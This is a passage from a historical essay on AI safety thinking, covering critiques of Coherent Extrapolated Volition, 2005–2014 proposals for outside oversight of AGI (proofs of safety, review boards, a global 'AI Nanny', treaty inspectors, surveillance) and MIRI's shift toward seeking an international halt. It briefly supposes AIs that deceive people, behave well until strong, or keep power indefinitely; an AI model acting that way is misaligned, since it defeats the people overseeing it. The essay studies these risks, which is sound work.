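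MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (last updated in May 2025), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, calls CEV "unworkable" for a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first try.

In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one way of combining people's wishes. Under this method, representatives of different people's wishes negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, a failed negotiation gives everyone else an expected value of:

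0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would give up the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw ruled out the method. He added that anyone who could not reliably notice such flaws, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Some recent writers reject the search for a single human will. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls CEV perhaps the purest form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and does not find that framing very useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares CEV's concern that people's current wishes may be confused or self-destructive, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims to help many people and organisations pursue their own goals, starting with the AI systems that developers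 are building now.

Like CEV, *Position* (2026) looks past people's present preferences to better ones, but it adds a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any goal requires them. Developers can already check an AI's accuracy and competence, but nobody can check a prediction of what humanity would want after long reflection. The minimum also requires honesty whatever people would want, which rules out the deception a CEV-based AI might use if it concluded that people's wiser selves would approve. Yudkowsky had argued against building in such principles because the programmers might choose the wrong ones. That risk is smaller with four principles than with a whole moral code, and a ban on deception would make it easier for people to find out whether the other three were working.

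## Proposals for outside oversight, 2005 to 2014

Coherent Extrapolated Volition would help people only if the AI had the goal its programmers meant to give it. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that a design would have that goal before anyone ran it. From 2006 other AI researchers argued that nobody could prove this. If they were right, somebody had to decide whether people should build AIs without such a proof. In 2003 Hibbard had been one of the few who wanted a government agency to decide. Over the next decade lawyers and computer scientists suggested public funders, open-source communities, review boards, treaty inspectors and a machine.

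### Whether anyone could prove an AI friendly

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote two blog posts in September 2006, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of friendly AI". Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cited the posts on the difficulty of stating Friendliness formally, which a proof of Friendliness would require. They added that the proof would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics and might also need a formal description of the AI's surroundings, although physics still has no complete and consistent theory.

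No test can determine, for every AI, whether it is safe. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a test could tell whether any given AI would ever do harm. Someone could then build an AI that runs a chosen program and does harm if and only if that program stops. Testing this AI would reveal whether the program stops, which Turing proved no test can do for every program.

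This result still allows proofs about particular designs. A regulator could reject every design without a proof, and would then never have to judge the hard cases.

Self-improvement adds another difficulty. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox traced it to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose an AI that acts only on what it can prove is designing a successor that reasons from the same axioms. To approve everything the successor might do, the AI would have to prove those axioms trustworthy, which it can't. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. An outside examiner who accepts stronger axioms than the AI's does not face this obstacle.

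A correct proof also depends on its assumptions. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, pointed out that cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, only for attackers to break them because the assumptions did not match how people used the protocols. With illustrative numbers, suppose a safety proof rests on 20 independent assumptions about hardware, people and the world, each 98% likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is:

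0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* raised the simpler worry that the proof itself might contain a mistake. It also said that any AI people could build would probably be very different from the idealised mathematics it was based on.

Yampolskiy and Fox accepted most of these difficulties but still made the problem their "grand challenge". They wanted every generation of a self-improving AI to produce a proof of its own safety, and of the safety of any upgrade, for outsiders to examine. This would make oversight much more practical, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and an examiner might be able to check a proof without being as clever as the AI. But the examiner would also have to judge the proof's assumptions, and if Legg was right, there would be no proof to check.

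### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI carried serious risks, but he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument that this outcome was "highly likely". According to excerpts in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel*, he therefore put one together himself.

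The economist Robin Hanson quoted the steps in a blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. Second, an AGI that began with roughly human values would probably soon lose them. Third, hard takeoffs are fairly likely once an AGI becomes intelligent enough, and people could do little to stop one. Fourth, a hard takeoff from an unproven design would very probably produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist.

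Goertzel found the step about random minds fairly plausible, although it matters least, since nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. He disagreed much more with the other steps. He thought human values were robust because they have evolved and already take many forms. He expected a hard takeoff only after an AI had reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and thought people would bring AI to that level fairly gradually.

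He was right that the argument does not support "highly likely" without strong premises. If an unproven AGI has a 70% chance of a hard takeoff, and a hard takeoff has a 70% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of disaster by this route is 49%. But even a 5% chance of human extinction would be ample reason to supervise AGI projects, so someone could reject the Scary Idea and still want strict oversight.

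The practical dispute was over the burden of proof. The institute wanted builders to show that a design was safe before they built it. Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs and study their ethics by experiment. A regulator who followed him would let work continue until an experiment gave cause for alarm. This approach relies on dangerous AIs misbehaving while they are still weak, and would work badly if they behaved well until they were strong.

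Yudkowsky gave another reason for doubting that builders could add safety late. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of going to a careless project that was about to destroy the world and showing its builders results that would make their AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked from the start with far more concern for safety than he saw in any AI project at the time. He was guessing about machines nobody had built, but an outside reviewer who took the guess seriously would want to see a project's plans as well as its finished AI.

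He also had personal reasons to doubt the builders' judgement. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled convincing one of them that making an AI friendly took more than finding the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm. The man was horrified that he had almost destroyed the world. Another would-be builder, whose project had funding, was a creationist. These anecdotes weaken his 2001 argument against review boards, which relied on the ability of the leading builders.

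In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, tried to find the source of the disagreement. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a long list of points on which Muehlhauser thought he and Goertzel agreed, including that AGI was likely within the century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that they differed about how to reason. He wanted people and AIs to come as close as they could to the ideal rules of probability and decision theory.

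Goertzel replied that the usual arguments for those rules assume a mind with unlimited computing power. For example, one axiom requires that every route to a conclusion give it the same probability, which a real mind has no time to ensure. Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can still approximate the ideal, and that science succeeded by coming closer to it than faith or tradition had. The exchange helps explain why the two sides wanted different evidence of safety. Someone who trusts formal ideals will naturally ask for a proof, whereas Goertzel put more trust in methods with a practical record.

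They also discussed an AI with the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of other goals, such as human ones. Muehlhauser was more persuasive, because a machine can pursue a goal very cleverly even if people find the goal stupid. But Goertzel's doubt was closer to whether a careful programmer would build such a machine, and Muehlhauser's argument does not make that likely.

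Hanson rejected the Scary Idea for different reasons. He was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought its creators would have little chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and a small, secretive team would have even less. But he expected competition to produce machines whose values people would dislike, perhaps suddenly. He saw little point in trying to prevent this soon, because he thought an attempt at world government would be more dangerous overall. That danger is a good reason to be wary of strict worldwide control, but it hardly applies to a grant-making body or a review board.

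### The AAAI panel and the case for doing nothing

Most AI researchers were less worried than either side. In 2008 and 2009, a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, considered the long-term future of AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that the panel found overall scepticism about the risk from AGI but thought more research on this and related subjects would be valuable.

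The panel was the profession's review of itself and did not supervise anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy took its findings as a sign that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, and concluded that regulation was unlikely in the near future. The findings are better evidence about opinion in the field than about the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy also noted that forecasts of AGI disagreed so widely that expertise in AI did not seem to make people good at predicting it. By that reasoning, nobody should have been very confident that AGI was either near or far away.

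Others argued more strongly for leaving the subject alone. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to devote to unlikely futures, and Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracted people from more immediate threats. The American judge Richard Posner took a middle position. He thought dedicated efforts against the danger could wait, but wanted people to gather information in the meantime.

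Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with a comparison to asteroids. On a pessimistic estimate, an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits Earth once in 100,000 years, or about a 0.1% chance per century. People generally consider asteroid defence worth studying, and AGI within a century seemed considerably more likely than such an impact. The comparison supports spending some money on research. It gives less support to restricting AI, because a restriction might delay something useful, while watching for asteroids hinders nobody.

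### Public funding in place of regulation

The legal scholar John McGinnis accepted that AGI could be dangerous, but he wanted governments to fund research into safe AGI rather than regulate it. Peer reviewers would choose the projects, relying on what applicants told them. They could refuse public money to a project they thought unsafe, but could not stop it from getting money elsewhere.

McGinnis's proposal was close to the selective support that the Singularity Institute had asked of private donors in 2001, but a government could spend far more than a small charity. Reviewers comparing many applications would also have less reason than the institute did to favour one design. They might still favour fashionable ideas, and if they shared the AAAI panel's scepticism, they might see little reason to fund safety at all.

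Despite his doubts about proof, Legg proposed an organisation that would fund safe AGI research the way venture capitalists fund companies. It would back several promising teams and cut off any that failed to make significant progress. The funder would regularly see each team's results and could credibly threaten to withdraw its money. But if it measured progress by an AI's capability, that threat would push teams to hurry, so the plan would depend heavily on the funder judging teams by safety.

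Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with those who saw funding for safety research as the main solution, but warned that people did not know which kinds of progress to speed up. Better communication networks, for example, might give a hostile AGI more machines to attack, or they might be harder to attack.

### Open-source development

Goertzel was building OpenCog, an AGI system whose code anyone could read, and he and Pitt thought open development was probably safer than secret development. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, even a saintly one. They also thought a closed group might lose control of its work if outsiders used force, somebody corrupted its leaders, or a member defected. In an open project, outside critics could look for flaws in the design and code. Goertzel and Pitt cited Linus's law, a programmers' saying that "given enough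 eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Under this arrangement, anyone with the necessary skill could be an overseer. Overseers could see the whole program and publish their criticisms, but they could not stop others from running it. They could also see how little of the safety work was finished. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that OpenCog's characters in virtual worlds had goals such as keeping up their energy and seeking company, and that nobody had chosen these goals specifically to promote friendliness.

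Reading code is less useful when an AI learns much of what it knows. An outsider could find a programming error in OpenCog, and might notice a badly chosen goal because some of the system's goals were explicit. A wrongly learned concept would be harder to find, because the outsider would need a copy of what the AI had learned and some way to interpret it.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists might copy an open project and build something terrible with it. They observed that instructions for many dangerous technologies were already public, yet terrorist groups had made little use of them, apparently because few of their members could turn public knowledge into working machines. They did not know how much protection this would continue to provide.

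The observation is even less reassuring about careless developers. A well-funded company in a hurry would have enough engineers to take an open AGI, remove whatever slows it down and release the result. Goertzel and Pitt themselves feared that "parties relatively unconcerned with ethics" would rush ahead once computers were fast enough, and open code would save those parties much work. They proposed starting serious development early, while slow hardware and poor tools would hold everyone back, so that the theory of AGI ethics could keep up. Hibbard also favoured open-source AI, but wanted regulation as well.

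Besides opening the code, Goertzel and Pitt wanted the public to help choose the AI's goals. They were impressed by the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 let people help draft a new policing law on a website anyone could edit, and by workshops in South Africa where opponents explored possible futures together as apartheid ended. They hoped people with very different views could agree on a blend of values through long discussions like these. This would give the public a say in the AI's goals, which code review does not, but the developers would still decide whether to build what the public had agreed on.

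### Research review boards

Yampolskiy and Fox considered AGI research without careful safety design unethical, and wanted boards to review it in advance. Their model was the institutional review boards that had overseen university research in the medical and social sciences since the 1970s, and had managed to regulate experiments despite limited formal powers. Biologists had also largely kept to the safety rules for recombinant DNA that they drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975, even though breaking them might have given a scientist an advantage over competitors. Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted review because an AI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer in experiments, a concern that came directly from medical ethics.

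Sotala and Yampolskiy described two related proposals, by Posner and by Grant Wilson. The three differed mainly in how far the reviewers' authority reached.

| Proposal | Reviewers | What they would examine | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox | AI experts with training in the ethics of advanced AI | Each AI research proposal, to decide whether it might lead to AGI | Possible AGI research, by means ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban |
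| Posner | A federal board for assessing catastrophic risks | Scientific projects in dangerous fields | Any project that posed an undue risk to human survival |
| Wilson | An international body of experts, set up by treaty | AGI and other possibly dangerous research | Research that raised a "reasonable level of concern", which states would then have to regulate or temporarily prohibit |

Wilson's proposal for regulating AGI was possibly the most detailed up to that time. It included ethical oversight bodies for researchers, ways to watch for abuses of dangerous technologies, and oversight of scientific publications. It was the only one of the three proposals that would have bound more than one country.

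Medical review works partly because a board can usually identify the people an experiment might hurt and make sure that they consent. An AGI experiment could affect everyone, and getting everyone's consent would be impossible. The medical boards that Yampolskiy and Fox admired also worked in universities, whereas much of the money for AGI might come from companies. A board without legal authority could do little about a company that never applied for review. Posner wanted a law requiring review, which would partly solve this problem.

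Goertzel and Pitt gave the best argument against the boards, though they were criticising bans in general. To decide whether a proposal might lead to AGI, a board needs to know where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI at a workshop, without reaching a definitive conclusion. Several parts of OpenCog were useful as ordinary software, and developers had written some of them for that purpose. A board could therefore approve each part as harmless without ever seeing a proposal for the whole.

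A board could reduce the problem by judging how dangerous an experiment is instead of whether it counts as AGI. It could ask, for example, how much computing power a program will have and whether it can rewrite itself. But researchers do not always know in advance what they will produce. The blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* describes somebody toying with advanced machine-learning code who unexpectedly finds that the system has become superintelligent. Advance review would miss this case unless the researcher had to return to the board after any surprising result.

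In 2001, Yudkowsky feared that an oversight board would dictate designs. Yampolskiy and Fox's board would instead decide which safety research to encourage and which projects to ban, but its mistakes could still be harmful.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel made a much more drastic proposal in a 2012 article, which asked whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to powerful surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots. As Sotala and Yampolskiy described it, the Nanny would help to abolish disease, poverty and involuntary death, and would forcibly prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI too early. Goertzel and Pitt added that it might also stop molecular nanotechnology and radical brain enhancement. Ordinary science would continue fairly freely.

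No other proposal of the period gave an overseer as much power to monitor or intervene. A Nanny would also remove the need for every country to enforce a treaty. But somebody would have to build it first, and that would be the most dangerous AGI project in the world, carried out without a Nanny's oversight. Goertzel and Pitt did not know how a Nanny could come to power ethically, and they accepted that it might behave unpredictably despite everyone's best efforts.

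The Nanny would eventually have to give up its power. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, it does so after a fixed time and hands control of the world to a more intelligent AGI. Goertzel and Pitt wanted it to give up power once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. A fixed date is easy to check, but people might not be ready by then. Goertzel and Pitt's condition avoids this problem, but if the Nanny decided when people understood enough, a small error in its standards could keep it in power forever.

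Goertzel had attacked the Singularity Institute for demanding guarantees, yet his Nanny would need very reliable goals. He could reply that the Nanny would not tend to modify itself radically, so its goals would have fewer chances to drift. That helps with drift but not with choosing the goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that the Nanny would need goals specified precisely enough to stop other AGIs without harming people, and they were not sure that these would be any easier to define than the goals of an AGI with no such restrictions.

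Another problem was that the Nanny might not be finished first. Goertzel and Pitt thought that the same technology might produce either a Nanny or a rapidly self-improving AGI, and that the Nanny might be harder to build. They imagined one team working on each, both starting from copies of the same code. In that race, OpenCog's openness would help the team building the self-improving AGI, even though Goertzel would rather the other team won.

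Goertzel and Pitt also suggested a less centralised arrangement, in which many AGIs of similar power and ethics would correct any member that went wrong. This would avoid giving one machine control of the world, but the AGIs would have to understand one another's thoughts, and OpenCog's mechanism for translating between them did not exist yet. They admitted that the arrangement would fail if one member improved itself much faster than the others could react. It would also fail if all the AGIs had the same fault.

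### Treaties and surveillance

Human governments could attempt some of the Nanny's work themselves. Carl Shulman suggested that they use early AIs to analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping to find out whether anyone was building a more advanced AGI. He also proposed machine inspectors to enforce treaties. A country could give such an inspector access to all its secrets, because the machine would be able to report only treaty violations. This would remove one of the main reasons that governments refuse inspections. Governments would still have to trust whoever built the inspector, since a hidden fault could cause it to leak secrets or miss one side's violations.

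Critics doubted that surveillance could find an AGI project. Nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure, and foreign countries can detect a test from a distance. Several writers thought AGI would need much less infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic, because cutting-edge research usually takes major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Gwern Branwen, like Hibbard in 2003, argued that governments could regulate the few factories that make advanced chips, and added that nobody could build such a factory in secret. Both arguments are weaker if AGI needs little hardware.

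Getting countries to agree might be harder than catching cheats. Goertzel and Pitt predicted that governments would do nothing before an "AGI Sputnik", an advance that made human-level AGI look achievable to the public and to politicians. Until then, ordinary AI would be too useful to restrict. Armies would not give up their planning systems, nor Wall Street firms their trading programs while foreign competitors kept theirs. After an AGI Sputnik, countries would be in a race, and treaties take years to negotiate. They thought a treaty would have time to work only if progress then stalled unexpectedly.

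James Miller feared that a country that believed a rival was about to build the first AGI might think a nuclear attack was worthwhile, even if most of its own population would die. He noted that every country would want to avoid this, but that most might still cheat on a treaty because they could so easily develop AGI in secret. Shulman thought the danger could push leaders to cooperate more than usual. The two predictions are compatible, since fear could lead leaders to sign a treaty and later break it.

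### Regulation as a medium-term measure

Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless counted regulation among the more promising options for the medium term. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which in 2001 had expected regulation to make matters worse. The two admitted the difficulties and added that interest groups would lobby to speed AGI up or slow it down. But they pointed out that many technologies had been successfully regulated internationally. They also considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and thought it worth preventing even for someone who doubted that regulation would work.

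They also argued that designing some AGIs to be safe is not enough, because a single careful team cannot stop others from building dangerous ones. A complete solution therefore has to make nearly all AGIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing much harm. They thought regulation might do this for a time, but in the long run people would need AGIs that were safe even when nobody restrained them. They expected research to produce these.

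Their support did not extend to giving up AGI altogether. They knew of no case in which people had permanently abandoned a general technology with so many uses. Anthony Berglas, whom they cited, had proposed destroying the fastest existing processors and making new ones less powerful, but he later told them he no longer thought this could work.

The precedents for outside oversight are weaker for AGI than for most technologies. Goertzel and Pitt noted that governments had slowed nuclear power, but that it belonged to one industry, had a clear definition and posed immediate risks. AGI had none of these features. The precedents support modest domestic rules, such as review of publicly funded research, better than they support a worldwide treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not choose between the two, and wrote that the most effective approach to regulation "remains unclear".

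They also thought persuading governments might not be enough. Developers who considered the fears overblown could obey the letter of a law while ignoring its purpose, so a regulator might have to convince the much larger number of people working in the field. The AAAI panel's scepticism suggests that these people would have needed a lot of convincing.

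## The Singularity Institute's changing role, 2005 to 2026

The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build an AI more intelligent than people. It later spent several years publicising the dangers of such an AI, and then worked on mathematics and software. By 2024 it was asking governments to stop anyone from building one.

### From building an AI to publicising the risk

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said that its founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI says it turned to AI safety around 2003. The change was probably more gradual, since in June 2001 Yudkowsky was already arguing that programmers had to design an AI to be Friendly, although he still hoped that all well-built AIs would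 converge on the same morality.

From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it held its Singularity Summit conference every year during that period. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. He also wanted the institute to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave abnormally.

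In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the institute's case in this period. They still thought that an AI indifferent to humans might use up what humans need to live. They mentioned Bill Joy's call for global restrictions but thought a restrictive treaty would be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. They preferred to promote Friendly AI.

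The institute admitted that it was too small to do all the research itself, and wanted to start research programmes that others would continue. One of these was on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win. This was a modest change from 2001, when the institute had given governments no role. It now wanted states to cooperate but still did not expect them to hold back the technology.

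### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. GiveWell (2010) published his view that donating to the institute was not a strong way to do good, though he planned to learn more. Early the next year he interviewed the institute's staff. The first activity Karnofsky (2011) recorded was a plan by Michael Vassar, the institute's president, to have a panel of recognised experts make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

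Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He asked readers to suppose that it had a seemingly airtight argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the institute switched the AI on. He thought the argument might contain a mistake or rest on a bad definition of safety. The AI might also have a flawed model of the world, which people might not notice until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them along the way.

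The 2010 paper had partly anticipated this. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee only what an AI was trying to do, not what would happen once it acted. Someone who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue cannot tell whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, but may be able to see that it searches for winning positions. This narrower guarantee is more feasible to prove, but it doesn't help if the programmers choose the wrong goal.

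Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. He said both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought an AGI that worked as a tool would be far safer, and could help people design a safe agent later.

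Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. He and Yudkowsky posted replies later that year. Yudkowsky protested that every critic had a different favourite solution and the institute could not have answered them all in advance. He had argued in 2008 that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software seemed to work without goals.

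The comparison with Google Maps is weaker for harder problems. A driver can see whether a route looks sensible, but nobody could check every consequence of a plan to reorganise an economy. The tool would have to select which consequences to show, and a poor selection could hide a disaster without any intent to deceive. Developers have also built many AI systems that act for their users, who often want a job done, not just planned.

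Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the right response was to develop security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI's later demand for a halt is based on much the same reasoning.

He also doubted that the institute's theory would ever be relevant, because it seemed to require a sudden jump to AGI, whereas specialised programs might transform the world first. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He was at least partly right, because the institute's 2001 design does not fit neural networks, although the problem it addressed remains.

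The rest of Karnofsky's criticism concerned the organisation. He saw few impressive endorsements and few goals that could be used to measure its progress. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the cause was so important. He rejected this argument, and noted in 2012 that the institute's most prominent people did too. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on this argument.

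Karnofsky thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that he went on to lead, later became a major funder. It had given the institute over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### The turn to mathematics

The institute gave up most of its public outreach shortly after Karnofsky's critique came out, but it cited other reasons for the change. MIRI's *2013 in Review* traced the decision to mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the sale and said the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them.

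The sale also required a new name, because people might confuse the institute with the university. According to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" was deliberately vague.

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI wrote that outreach by Oxford and Cambridge had a prestige MIRI couldn't match. It chose mathematics over the philosophy of Friendly AI partly because good philosophical work was hard to buy, and partly because mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours after it appeared on the institute's blog.

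That result came from a four-person workshop in November 2012 and concerned Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The participants found a way around this by letting a system assign probabilities to its own statements instead of declaring them true or false. They hoped that such work would help with Löb's theorem, the obstacle to an AI proving its successor trustworthy.

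MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. This addressed Karnofsky's complaint that its staff spent their time on other things. But how quickly a problem attracts mathematicians is a poor guide to how much solving it would improve safety. The institute also assumed it could gradually turn the philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, into mathematical ones.

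The institute had not entirely given up the idea of building AI. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) describes a compromise between Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky over a new mission statement. Yudkowsky usually talked about the institute or something equivalent creating Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser was less sure that it should try. The statement put research and raising awareness first, but allowed for the institute to build an AI if necessary.

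In 2017 the institute started a more ambitious programme, most of it unpublished. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) explains that Nate Soares, the executive director, had hoped to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

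The failure is good evidence that this small group could not replace neural networks within three years. Making neural networks safe is a different project, so the failure is weaker evidence that nobody can do that. Soares and his colleagues were already pessimistic about most other people's proposals before their own project failed. Outsiders could not easily learn from the failure because the institute had kept most of the work private.

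### Oxford, the Lifeboat Foundation and the growth of a field

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, giving the subject an academic base. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach and strategy research to Oxford and a few other groups. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer and brought many of the arguments to a much wider public. This division of work suited both institutes, but Bostrom's institute depended on Oxford, which closed it in April 2024.

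The Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit started by Eric Klien, recruited large advisory boards and proposed a "shield" against each of many dangers, including an AIShield against unfriendly AI. Despite its large boards, it had much less influence on AI research than the other two.

Scholars have begun to study how this small circle came to influence a field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. People who joined through one activity often took part in others, and many went on to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community's moral convictions shape what it claims to know.

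This helps explain how Yudkowsky's ideas could spread without his institute building anything. Donors also mattered, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million covered more than half of the institute's spending.

People disagree about whether the influence was good. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argue that it harms people now in the name of a distant utopia. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was even partly right, the institute's publicity helped create the race to build AGI, which the institute later wanted to stop.

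### The demand for a halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. He wanted an enforceable international agreement, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI adopted his call for a moratorium that year. In its 2024 update, MIRI made an international halt its first objective, supported by public communication, and expected both to take priority over research. It later described its aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

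Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, gave two reasons. The institute had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than expected, and made it seem more likely that developers could build a dangerous AGI with few new ideas.

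Bourgon's other reason was that politics looked less hopeless. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This was far more attention than the few minutes Brad Sherman had got in 2003, but asking about the danger did not commit Schumer to a ban.

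Bourgon thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a project or a whole field later. This is easier for a government to agree to, because it can prepare for an emergency without accepting that one has begun.

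By December 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). It expected to spend $5.6 million that year and did not know how many of its old funders would pay for political work.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose exactly what the AIs will want. They also argued that a superintelligence with slightly wrong desires would have no reason to keep people alive. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's old objection to Hibbard's smiling faces, but applies it to the technology companies now use.

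### The draft treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and provides for monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI systems.

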